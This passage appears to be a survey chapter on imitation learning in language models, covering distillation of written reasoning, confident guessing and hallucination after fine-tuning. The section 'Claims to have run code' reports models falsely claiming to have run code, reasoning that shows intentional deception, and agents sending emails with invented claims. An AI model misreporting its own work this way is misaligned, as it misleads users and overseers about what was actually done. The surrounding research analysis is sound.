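Paul Christiano proposed *iterated amplification* as a way to use the loop for questions that no program can score. In each round, a model learns to imitate a group made up of a person and many copies of the previous model. The person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives these to the copies, and combines their answers. The copies take the place of the search. Jones describes the AlphaZero loop as an "amplification process".

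The human work behind each answer grows quickly from group to group. Suppose the original model imitates one person working alone, and the person in each later group consults ten copies of the latest model. An answer then represents 11 sessions of human work in the first group, 111 in the second, and 1,111,111 in the sixth. To imitate the sixth group exactly, a single model would have to reproduce the result of more than a million sessions.

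The model can imitate the group's work only if that work has a shortcut. Some problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, probably have none. Letting the model reason in writing only delays the problem, because the work grows about tenfold per round and eventually exceeds any fixed length of reasoning. As Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of *Against mimicry*, the group must therefore at some point do more than one model can imitate.

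From then on, the helpers are imperfect copies of the previous group. In Go, the results of later games can expose an imperfect copy's mistakes, but amplification has no such results. If each copy is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and the person needs all ten answers and catches no mistakes, the group is right 90% of the time. Even if the next model imitates that group perfectly, a group made up of the person and ten copies of that model is right only 37% of the time. The person could catch some errors by asking several copies the same question, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

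## Learning from written-out reasoning

A learner that imitates written reasoning can do the reasoning itself, whereas one that imitates a chess engine has to choose its moves without the engine's search. Suppose the demonstrator in the multiplication example works out 347 × 268 on paper instead of using a calculator, and writes 2,776 + 20,820 + 69,400 = 92,996. A learner that imitates the whole line does additional computation for each token it writes, and each step is easier than working out the whole product at once.

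### Copying the working along with the answer

Researchers call this method chain-of-thought distillation. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual procedure. For each question x with a known right answer y, a teacher model writes some working r and an answer ŷ. A program keeps only the examples in which ŷ = y. The learner then minimises

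−Σ log P(r, ŷ | x),

which is the ordinary log loss with a term for every token of the working and the answer. In a solution with 5,000 tokens of working and a 5-token answer, 99.9% of the terms concern the working. The filter is the same as in STaR and has the same weaknesses.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*, tested how much the written-out reasoning matters. They trained two models on the same problems, either with the reference answers alone or with full solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

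| Learner | Before training | Answers only | Full solutions | Shortened solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.8% | 25.4% | 35.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 35.4% | 48.3% | 51.1% |

Training on answers alone made both models worse. They already wrote out some of their working when they solved problems, and this training may have taught them to stop.

The last column is the researchers' own method, which finds the shortest opening of the teacher's solution that the learner rates as sufficient, has the learner finish the solution, and keeps the result if the answer is right. So part of each training example is in the learner's own style.

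### DeepSeek's distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method's best-known success. DeepSeek trained a large reasoning model by reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, which averaged 5,355 tokens. The smaller models got no reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the examples were solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek had sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read.

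In the table, AIME is an American high-school math contest, MATH-500 is a set of competition math problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Learner, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
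| Learner, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Learner, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter learner scores within about 7 points of its teacher on AIME. The smallest learner beats GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, on both mathematics tests but trails it in science and programming. This may be because written steps give a small model more computation but can't supply facts it never stored.

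DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for a model of the same size trained to copy R1's solutions. Evidently, a model of this size could learn a good way of reasoning more easily by copying it than by discovering it through reinforcement learning.

Long reasoning helps partly because later steps can use or correct earlier ones, not just because it uses more computation. Separate attempts can't build on each other in this way. When GPT-4o attempted each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

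### Small learners and long solutions

Very small models often do better when they learn from shorter solutions or from a smaller teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters for *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, using solutions to problems from MATH, a collection with 7,500 training problems. They compared long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that often reconsiders its steps, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. They also compared an ordinary teacher of 72 billion parameters with one of 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for seven of the ten learners.

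| Learner | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

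All five learners with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long solutions. The evidence on teacher size is weaker, since the smaller teacher was better only for the three smallest learners. Some of the differences are also tiny. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the five-test average by 0.7 points.

Li and colleagues blame the limited capacity of small models, particularly their limited knowledge of mathematics. Training on long solutions harmed a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size. This may also explain why DeepSeek's smallest learner did so well. It started from a mathematics model and also trained on about a hundred times as many examples.

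### Learners that got worse

Li and colleagues compared their trained models with each other, but not with the same models before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code and data, added the missing comparison, and found that distillation had made the models worse at mathematics in most cases. The original comparisons therefore mainly show which kind of training harmed the models less.

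The same problem affects a remedy that Li and colleagues proposed, mixing one long solution with every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 with this mixture, better than with either kind alone, but the code for mixed training updated the network only a tenth as often. Kajitsuka and colleagues ran a similar test that mixed solutions from large and small teachers. With equally few updates, a 7-billion-parameter learner trained on the large teacher's solutions alone did at least as well as one trained on the mixture. They suspect that too many updates pull a well-tuned model away from a good starting point, though they haven't ruled out other causes, such as a mismatch between the teacher's and learner's styles.

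They then turned to BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. To make sure the learners had something to learn, they used only the 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the untrained learners by more than 30 points on average. The learners had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and were always smaller than their teachers. The data from each teacher included every training problem it had solved, whereas Li and colleagues had used only problems that both teachers solved.

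Kajitsuka and colleagues identified a *capacity gap* when the less capable teacher produced better learners at the smallest sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed for larger learners.

| Teachers compared | Tasks on which distillation helped | Of these, tasks with a capacity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 72 billion parameters | 11 | 8 |
| Short and long solutions | 10 | 2 |

The result on eight of the eleven tasks does not refute the capacity gap, and Kajitsuka and colleagues don't claim that it does. But the counts are uncertain, because most of them rest on single training runs and about 100 test questions per task. When they repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds, no capacity gap was consistent across the seeds. With teachers from another model family, Gemma 2, they found a gap in one of five tasks.

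When one teacher was much better than the other at a task, its learners were better or about as good at every learner size. Much of this advantage came from the number of examples. On a bracket-closing task, the larger teacher solved 90 training problems and the smaller one 49, and their learners' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both sets of learners trained on only the 44 problems both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to about 3 points.

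Distillation was unreliable when the teachers had a smaller lead. On an object-counting task, where they led by 29 points, training lowered a 7-billion-parameter learner's score from 82% to between 40% and 56%, depending on the teacher.

### What the smallest learners keep

*Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that very small models pick up the style of long reasoning more easily than its benefits. The researchers trained three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on solutions to MATH problems. They used low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that limited the change in each weight matrix to 16 directions.

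Each teacher was a blend of a reasoning model and a short-answer model. As the researchers increased the share of the short-answer model, the teacher at some point stopped writing long, hesitant monologues. Adapters trained on teachers from before that point shared 5 to 8 of their 16 directions, and adapters trained on teachers from after it mostly lacked these directions. The researchers then deleted the shared directions from learners that had imitated a pure reasoning model. The table gives averages over nine combinations of teacher and learner on 200 test problems.

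| Learner | Words such as "wait", per 1,000 | Tokens per solution | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4 | 813 | 26.9% |
| After imitating a reasoning model | 22.0 | 4,820 | 13.9% |
| With the shared directions deleted | 0.6 | 1,075 | 24.7% |

Imitating the reasoning model roughly halved accuracy, and deleting a few directions restored most of the lost accuracy. Many of the long solutions repeated themselves, and some of the drop came from solutions that hit the length limit. The researchers also added the shared directions, at double strength, to learners that had imitated a short-answer model. These learners then used the hesitant words, but finished at most 23% of their solutions. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that long solutions mainly changed how likely their learners were to use words such as "wait" and "but".

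It is less certain that these directions are special. In five of the nine combinations, Kim and colleagues couldn't clearly distinguish the effect of deleting these directions from that of deleting the strongest directions in the adapter. The study also provides little evidence about larger learners, which benefit more from long solutions.

### Removing the steps again

Long reasoning is slow, so some researchers train a model on the working and then make it answer without writing any. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, do this gradually. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. Training then removes the first token of the working, later the second, and so on until only the answer is left. If the working has tokens z₁ to z_m and training has removed s of them, the loss is

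−log P(z\_(s+1), …, z\_m, y | x).

For seven-digit numbers, the written-out reasoning has 148 tokens. Training removed 8 of them per pass through the data, so it took about 19 passes to remove them all. Removing 16 per pass worked less well, as did removing tokens from the end instead of the beginning.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters.

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Writes out the working | Working gradually removed |
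|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

For nine-digit numbers, the full working has 246 tokens, and the model that skips it answers 11 times as fast. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so it presumably does many of the written steps in parallel. As with parity, training on answers alone had failed to find a method that the network could represent. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had earlier trained an extra network to predict the internal states of a teacher that wrote out its working. That method reached 97% accuracy on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones.

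Gradually removing the written steps also has limits. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed to write out some of the steps. A version that did so got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as one that wrote out every step.

The results were also weaker on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained on answers only, 51% after the working was gradually removed, and 68% with full working. For Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the scores were 28%, 31% and 74%. The working in GSM8K is only about 20 tokens long, less than a tenth as long as for nine-digit multiplication, so length alone doesn't determine whether a model can learn to do without it. Multiplication is probably easier to learn this way because it repeats the same procedure every time, while each word problem needs its own.

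Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, removed the steps all at once. They applied slow, multi-step methods to unlabelled questions and kept the results that were consistent enough, for example when repeated runs agreed. They then trained the model to give those results immediately. Wrong answers can pass this filter if the model makes the same mistake every time.

According to a Chinese-language summary posted by Chaitin, the fast model learned to ignore biased opinions and irrelevant details in a question, to answer some reasoning questions as if it had first clarified them, and to grade other models' answers in detail. In some cases it did better than the slow method. But it did not learn complex mathematical reasoning, as The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails* also reports. The methods it learned mostly help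 a model select what to attend to, which may need fewer sequential steps than mathematics.

More recent methods keep some of the extra computation but drop the words. In *CoLT* (2026), the model produces a fixed number of internal vectors, one at a time, each becoming the input for the next position. If the original reasoning has 200 tokens and the model uses five vectors, each stands for 40 tokens. The model gets five extra rounds of processing before it answers, but nobody can read its reasoning.

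These methods differ in what they train the internal steps on. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes one predecessor, Coconut, as training only on the final answer, and another, CODI, as matching the reasoning as a whole. *SIM-CoT* gives each internal step its own target and reports that this makes training more stable.

### Text whose working nobody recorded

Most of the text that language models learn from doesn't include the reasoning that produced it. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting such text is harder than writing it. A scientist runs an experiment and reports the results, but a model reading the paper from the beginning has to predict the results from the description of the method. A model could therefore match the ability of everyone who wrote its training text and still have much room to reduce its loss.

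The experiment partly involves an information gap, because the author saw the outcome, while a proof that took its author an hour of thought involves a computation gap. Yudkowsky's argument is about what training rewards, and it doesn't show that a network will succeed. A network that can't reproduce the hour of thought may learn something close to policy averaging instead.

Ruan and colleagues tried to give the model some of the thought missing from the text. They split web pages about mathematics into passages of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini to write the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each one. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to write this background and reasoning, followed by the passage. Each training run in the table was allotted 8 billion tokens.

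| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different web pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million tokens, with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens, with thoughts inserted | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Part of the gain must come from GPT-4o-mini, which is much more capable than TinyLlama. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, and they helped less. The learner also benefits from writing thoughts when it solves problems. When the researchers made it reason in ordinary text instead of the format for thoughts, its MATH score fell to 20.3%.

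GPT-4o-mini could see each passage while it wrote the thought, so it could give away things that nobody would have thought of beforehand. Ruan and colleagues' second method, in which the learner writes its own thoughts, has a safeguard against this. For each passage X, the learner samples four thoughts and picks one at random, giving each thought Z a weight of

p(Z) · p(X|Z) / q(Z|X).

Here p(Z) is the probability that the learner would write the thought before seeing the passage, p(X|Z) is the probability of the passage given that thought, and q(Z|X) is the probability of writing the thought after seeing the passage.

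Suppose one thought recalls a useful formula and has probabilities of 1%, 50% and 2%, which gives it a weight of 0.25. Another simply states the result in advance, with probabilities of 0.1%, 90% and 2%, for a weight of 0.045. The second thought makes the passage easier to predict, but the learner is over five times as likely to pick the first. (Real probabilities of whole sentences are far smaller.)

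The learner first trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts about 240 million tokens of text. It then repeatedly wrote thoughts for a separate 1.92 billion tokens and retrained on them. Its MATH score improved over three rounds, or four when the researchers fine-tuned it before testing. Its GSM8K score levelled off after the second round.

Reconstructed thoughts can't help with every text. For Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors, a model can easily write a thought that names a factor only if it already has the factors.

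## Whether the imitator guesses with confidence

A model that has read the product of two large primes but can't factor it still has to write something. In its training data, two definite numbers always followed such a product, so it writes two definite numbers. In 2021 the AI researcher Leo Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that imitation leads to this kind of guessing whenever the demonstrator has more information than the learner.

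### How a gap becomes a guess

Suppose an assistant always knows which airport her employer is flying from, so when he writes "book me a taxi to the airport", she books one without asking. A model learns from records of these messages and bookings, which don't mention the flights. If 70% of the flights leave from Heathrow and 30% from Gatwick, the model with the lowest log loss sends 70% of its taxis to Heathrow and 30% to Gatwick, and it never asks which airport he means because the assistant never did.

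The 70–30 split is an example of policy averaging. Gao points out that you would get exactly the same action probabilities by picking a value for the missing fact at random, according to how likely it is given what the learner can see, and then doing what the demonstrator would do after observing that value. A perfect imitator therefore behaves like someone who guesses the missing fact and then acts as if they had seen it. This only describes behaviour, so the network needn't settle on an airport internally before it writes the booking.

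Developers can try to give the model all the information the demonstrator had, but if they forget something, the model will guess the missing information and continue, and nothing in its output will reveal the problem. Gao considers the opposite mismatch less dangerous. A model that has more information than its demonstrator asks for information it doesn't need, and then doesn't use what it has, so its decisions are as poor as the demonstrator's.

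### When to use the calculator

The learner can guess with confidence even when it sees everything the demonstrator saw. In Gao's calculator case, the learner is worse at mental arithmetic than the demonstrator but uses the calculator no more often.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a right answer earns 1 point and each use of the calculator subtracts 0.05. The demonstrator gets 99% of two-digit products right in her head, so she uses the calculator only for larger numbers, which make up a fifth of the questions. The learner gets 40% of two-digit products right without the calculator.

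| Average points | Demonstrator | Imitator | Learner that always uses the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit products (80% of questions) | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Larger products (20%) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All questions | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

The imitator would nearly double its score if it always used the calculator, but this would increase its log loss, because the demonstrator never used the calculator for small products. The demonstrator chose whether to use it based only on the size of the numbers, which the imitator can see, so the imitator predicts that choice perfectly. All its loss comes from the digits of the answers.

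Training the learner to earn points instead of to imitate would push it towards using the calculator. For this reason, Gao expects reinforcement learning to correct overconfidence, though a badly chosen reward causes other problems.

### Calibrated about the demonstrator

Gao's title can be reconciled with the result that log loss favours calibrated probabilities. That result concerns the probability the learner gives to each possible output, whereas a user normally sees one output and no probabilities. In the earlier example with three missing digits, the learner correctly gave each of the thousand candidate products a probability of 0.1%, then printed one of them as the answer.

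An imitator learns when to write hedges such as "I'm not sure" by predicting the demonstrator, so its hedges don't indicate how often the imitator itself is wrong. Suppose the demonstrator hedges before 2% of her answers, with no pattern that the imitator can detect. A perfect imitator also hedges before 2% of its answers, even if 60% of all its answers are wrong. Its probabilities are still calibrated as predictions of what the demonstrator would write, so a developer who can read them, or who asks the same question ten times, may notice the guessing.

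There is even a sense in which calibration causes false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that a language model that predicts text well should make some facts up even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result. Their simplest bound, for a model trained only on true statements, is

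error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is how often the model writes something false. The misjudgement rate is how often the model would be wrong if someone used its probabilities to sort true statements from false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration. When |E| is much larger than |V| and the model is calibrated, the error rate is at least about twice the misjudgement rate.

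For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound is close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise writes "I don't know" makes no such errors, but it fails to predict the training text.

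Kalai and colleagues also list hard computations among the causes. An encrypted message has a definite meaning, but a model may have no feasible way to work it out. In a much easier example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give the number only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, spelled the word out and found one D. Part of the difficulty is that these models receive words in chunks instead of letters, and spelling the word out separates the letters. R1 didn't need any new facts, so V3's wrong answers were confident guesses where more steps would have helped.

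### Taking its own guesses as evidence

A model's guess stays in the text and becomes part of the input for what it writes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses how this affects later predictions. In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's games doesn't know, so it reasonably picks each box half the time. But if it then predicts what is in the box it chose, it predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in its training data contained one.

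The model has treated its own choice as if the expert had made it. Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box opened and o what the model observes afterwards. A model that counts the choice as evidence calculates

P(θ|a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ, a),

but for a choice it made itself, the correct formula is

P(θ|do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks an action the agent chose without knowing θ. The second formula leaves out P(a|θ), the expert's tendency to pick the right box.

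The mistake can persist despite contrary evidence. Suppose the expert is right 99% of the time, and a sensor that reports what is in the box is right 90% of the time. The model opens box 1 at random, and the sensor reports a frog. The correct formula now gives a 10% chance that the prize is in box 1, but a model that treats its own choice as evidence still puts the chance at 92%.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer the menu has cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it, and it agrees that the menu has tacos, but when he asks again, it says cheeseburgers again.

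Guessing is sometimes harmless in this analysis. An agent that samples a possible state of the world, acts as if it were true and then learns only from the consequences is using Thompson sampling, a well-known method of exploration. Under broad conditions, such an agent eventually behaves like the expert. The problem also disappears if the observations reveal which situation the agent is in.

Their mathematics covers hidden facts, but an unfinished calculation could have the same effect. If a model wrongly writes 347 × 268 = 92,396 halfway through a longer solution, it will tend to build on that number, because the number at that point was right in the texts it learned from. The model could catch this error by noticing that 92,396 isn't a multiple of 268, whereas it couldn't check the contents of a closed box. Whether it looks for the error depends on whether its demonstrators wrote out such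 checks and whether it has room to do the same.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Most tests of Gao's idea use facts instead of calculations. The demonstrator and the learner get the same question, but the demonstrator remembers the answer and the learner may never have seen it, so the gap between them is in information.

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman applied a similar argument to fine-tuning. The Decoder reports an example in which the training data pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model has already learned this fact, fine-tuning trains it to answer from memory. If it hasn't, fine-tuning trains it to produce answers for which it has no basis. The people who write the data can't prevent this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman predicted that small models trained on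 ChatGPT's answers would make things up more often, since they have learned fewer facts than ChatGPT.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and points out that the model could memorise the unknown answer. That would be harmless but not very useful, because developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and the general behaviour it would learn from these is making things up. A small model might also learn to refuse questions it could have answered, by copying a large model's refusals.

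One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT study, models trained on demonstrations made up fewer facts than either the original model or models further trained with reinforcement learning. Another replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest model.

For a controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on simple questions about people, places and organisations. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right in 170 attempts with varying prompts.

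The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. Across all the runs, accuracy on new questions, in percent, closely followed the formula

36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. In the worst case, a model trained to the end on unknown facts alone got only 55.8% of the questions right that the original model had answered reliably. A model trained on well-known facts got 98.4% of them right.

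The damage extended to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis in its knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists other controlled studies that found more false statements after such training, including in long answers.

### Forgetting or guessing

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the damage with newer models and then tested this explanation. They invented towns and taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters which country each one was in. Some towns had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. The two kinds were equally unknown to the model, so if training on unknown facts teaches a habit of guessing, both should do about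 the same damage.

After the model learned a million new facts about towns with plausible names, its accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak. When the towns had random codes for names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the model learned. In a test with 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues also replaced parts of the plausible names with code. The loss in accuracy grew steadily as the names became more like real ones, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

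Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, also makes the model more likely to answer that Milan is in Greece. Consistent with this, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to give the answers from those facts even in unrelated contexts.

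This removes much of the support the 2024 experiments seemed to give Schulman's argument. But both studies mainly measured forgetting, because accuracy can fall only on questions the model could have answered. Gao's argument is about questions the model could never answer.

### The average of the unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested those questions directly. They start from the idea that a model can't learn the right response to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss by learning one response distribution for all of them. This "blind guess" is

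P\* = argmin Σ L(P, s),

where the sum covers the unfamiliar examples, s is the training signal for each one, and L is the loss. With log loss, P\* is the average of the demonstrated answers to those examples, so it is a form of policy averaging. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on it for unfamiliar questions in use.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with four options. For the first, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and for the second, half were B and half were C. The training changed how the models guessed without changing what they knew. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

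A second experiment used open-ended trivia questions. A model trained on the right answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model wrote that instead of a wrong answer. As a control, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random. The resulting model wrote "I don't know" about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

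The control fits Gao's argument well. A model can learn to admit ignorance from demonstrations, but only if the demonstrator admits ignorance on the questions the model can't answer. A demonstrator who writes "I don't know" only when she doesn't know the answer herself usually won't do that. The experiments also show that a model can detect unfamiliarity, so confident guessing isn't inevitable.

### Exams that reward guessing

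Kalai and colleagues offer a rival explanation for why models keep guessing after developers have trained them further. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who select models for high scores on such tests therefore also select for guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

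In Kang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning, the model's response to unfamiliar questions depended strongly on the scoring rule. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four answers averaged (2 − 3 − 3 − 3)/4 = −1.75 points. When declining to answer also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, it declined more often as the questions became less familiar.

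Grading can't fully explain the guessing, because Kang and colleagues' other models guessed after training on demonstrations alone, with no score to maximise. Kalai and colleagues trace the first errors to learning to predict text, which is itself imitation, and use grading only to explain why later training fails to remove them.

Later training can also make the probabilities themselves less reliable. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after it had learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning. Even someone who can read the probabilities then has a harder time telling when the model is guessing.

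### Claims to have run code

An imitator can also copy a description of work that it didn't do. A demonstrator who has run a program might write "I ran the code and got 92,996". The number is hard to predict, but the words before it are easy, and the imitator lowers its log loss by predicting them whether or not it can run code.

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Halstead and Westover describe a related failure in o3-mini. They gave it a program and asked it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They say that models sometimes claim to have done tasks they cannot do, and that with difficult requests like this one, the written reasoning frequently shows that the deception is intentional.

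Newer models still invent things about their work, though not always tools. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as agents in a shared project. Over two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or invented claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

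Imitation can explain where a phrase like "I ran the code" comes from, but it is at best part of the reason o3 uses such phrases. According to the o3 system card, OpenAI trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it can use tools such as Python while it reasons. It may therefore have got into the habit of running code in training and kept describing that work in conversations without the tool. Graders may also have preferred answers in which the model claimed to have checked its work, and neither explanation requires a human demonstrator.

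Halstead and Westover's interpretation fits imitation less well, because a model that reasons about how to hide a shortcut has a record that its answer is a guess, and an agent that guesses in the way Gao describes doesn't need to keep one. Halstead and Westover also discuss other hypotheses, and suggest that the behaviour could follow from how OpenAI trains models to reason about its rules.

Researchers could measure the effect of imitation by training two copies of a model without reinforcement learning, one on the original demonstrations and the other on the same demonstrations with every mention of tool use removed.

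### Teachers who have seen the solution

The clearest evidence that imitation can remove signs of doubt comes from mathematics. In *self-distillation*, one model acts as both teacher and student, but the teacher receives information the student lacks, such as a worked solution. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how this information changes what the teacher writes.

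They used DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters and 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. They counted uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The full solution in the table includes the long reasoning, which the final write-up leaves out.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Words of doubt per response |
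|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response it had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The researchers then trained the model on 800 of its own correct responses. In one version it had written them without help, and in the other it had written them after seeing the full solution.

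| Test | Before training | Trained on unaided responses | Trained on solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

All 1,600 training responses were correct, so bad answers can't explain the drop. Kim and colleagues argue that the guided responses taught the model to reason as confidently as someone who already knows the solution. Without the solution, it then missed its own mistakes.

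But the guided responses were also only about a sixth as long. A model that imitates them does less computation before it answers, which could lower its scores even if its expressions of doubt were useless. To get closer to the cause, the researchers penalised the ten words directly. They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that gives each token an "advantage", a number that determines whether training makes the token more or less likely. For the ten words they replaced the advantage A with

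min(A, −0.5),

so that training made these words less likely even in correct solutions. Responses became shorter and performance fell, though by less than with solution-guided self-distillation.

This is good evidence that suppressing the words contributes to the damage, but it doesn't separate doubt from computation. A model that writes "wait" usually goes on to check something, and it may skip the check if it never writes the word. Words of doubt also aren't always useful. In the earlier experiments with very small models, learners that copied them became worse at mathematics.

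### A solution is not the same as a search

The question determines the answer to a mathematics problem, so a teacher with enough computation could find the answer without seeing a solution. Reading a solution therefore substitutes for extra computation, much as using a calculator does. But a teacher that has read a solution hasn't necessarily done the work behind it, and may not be able to teach it.

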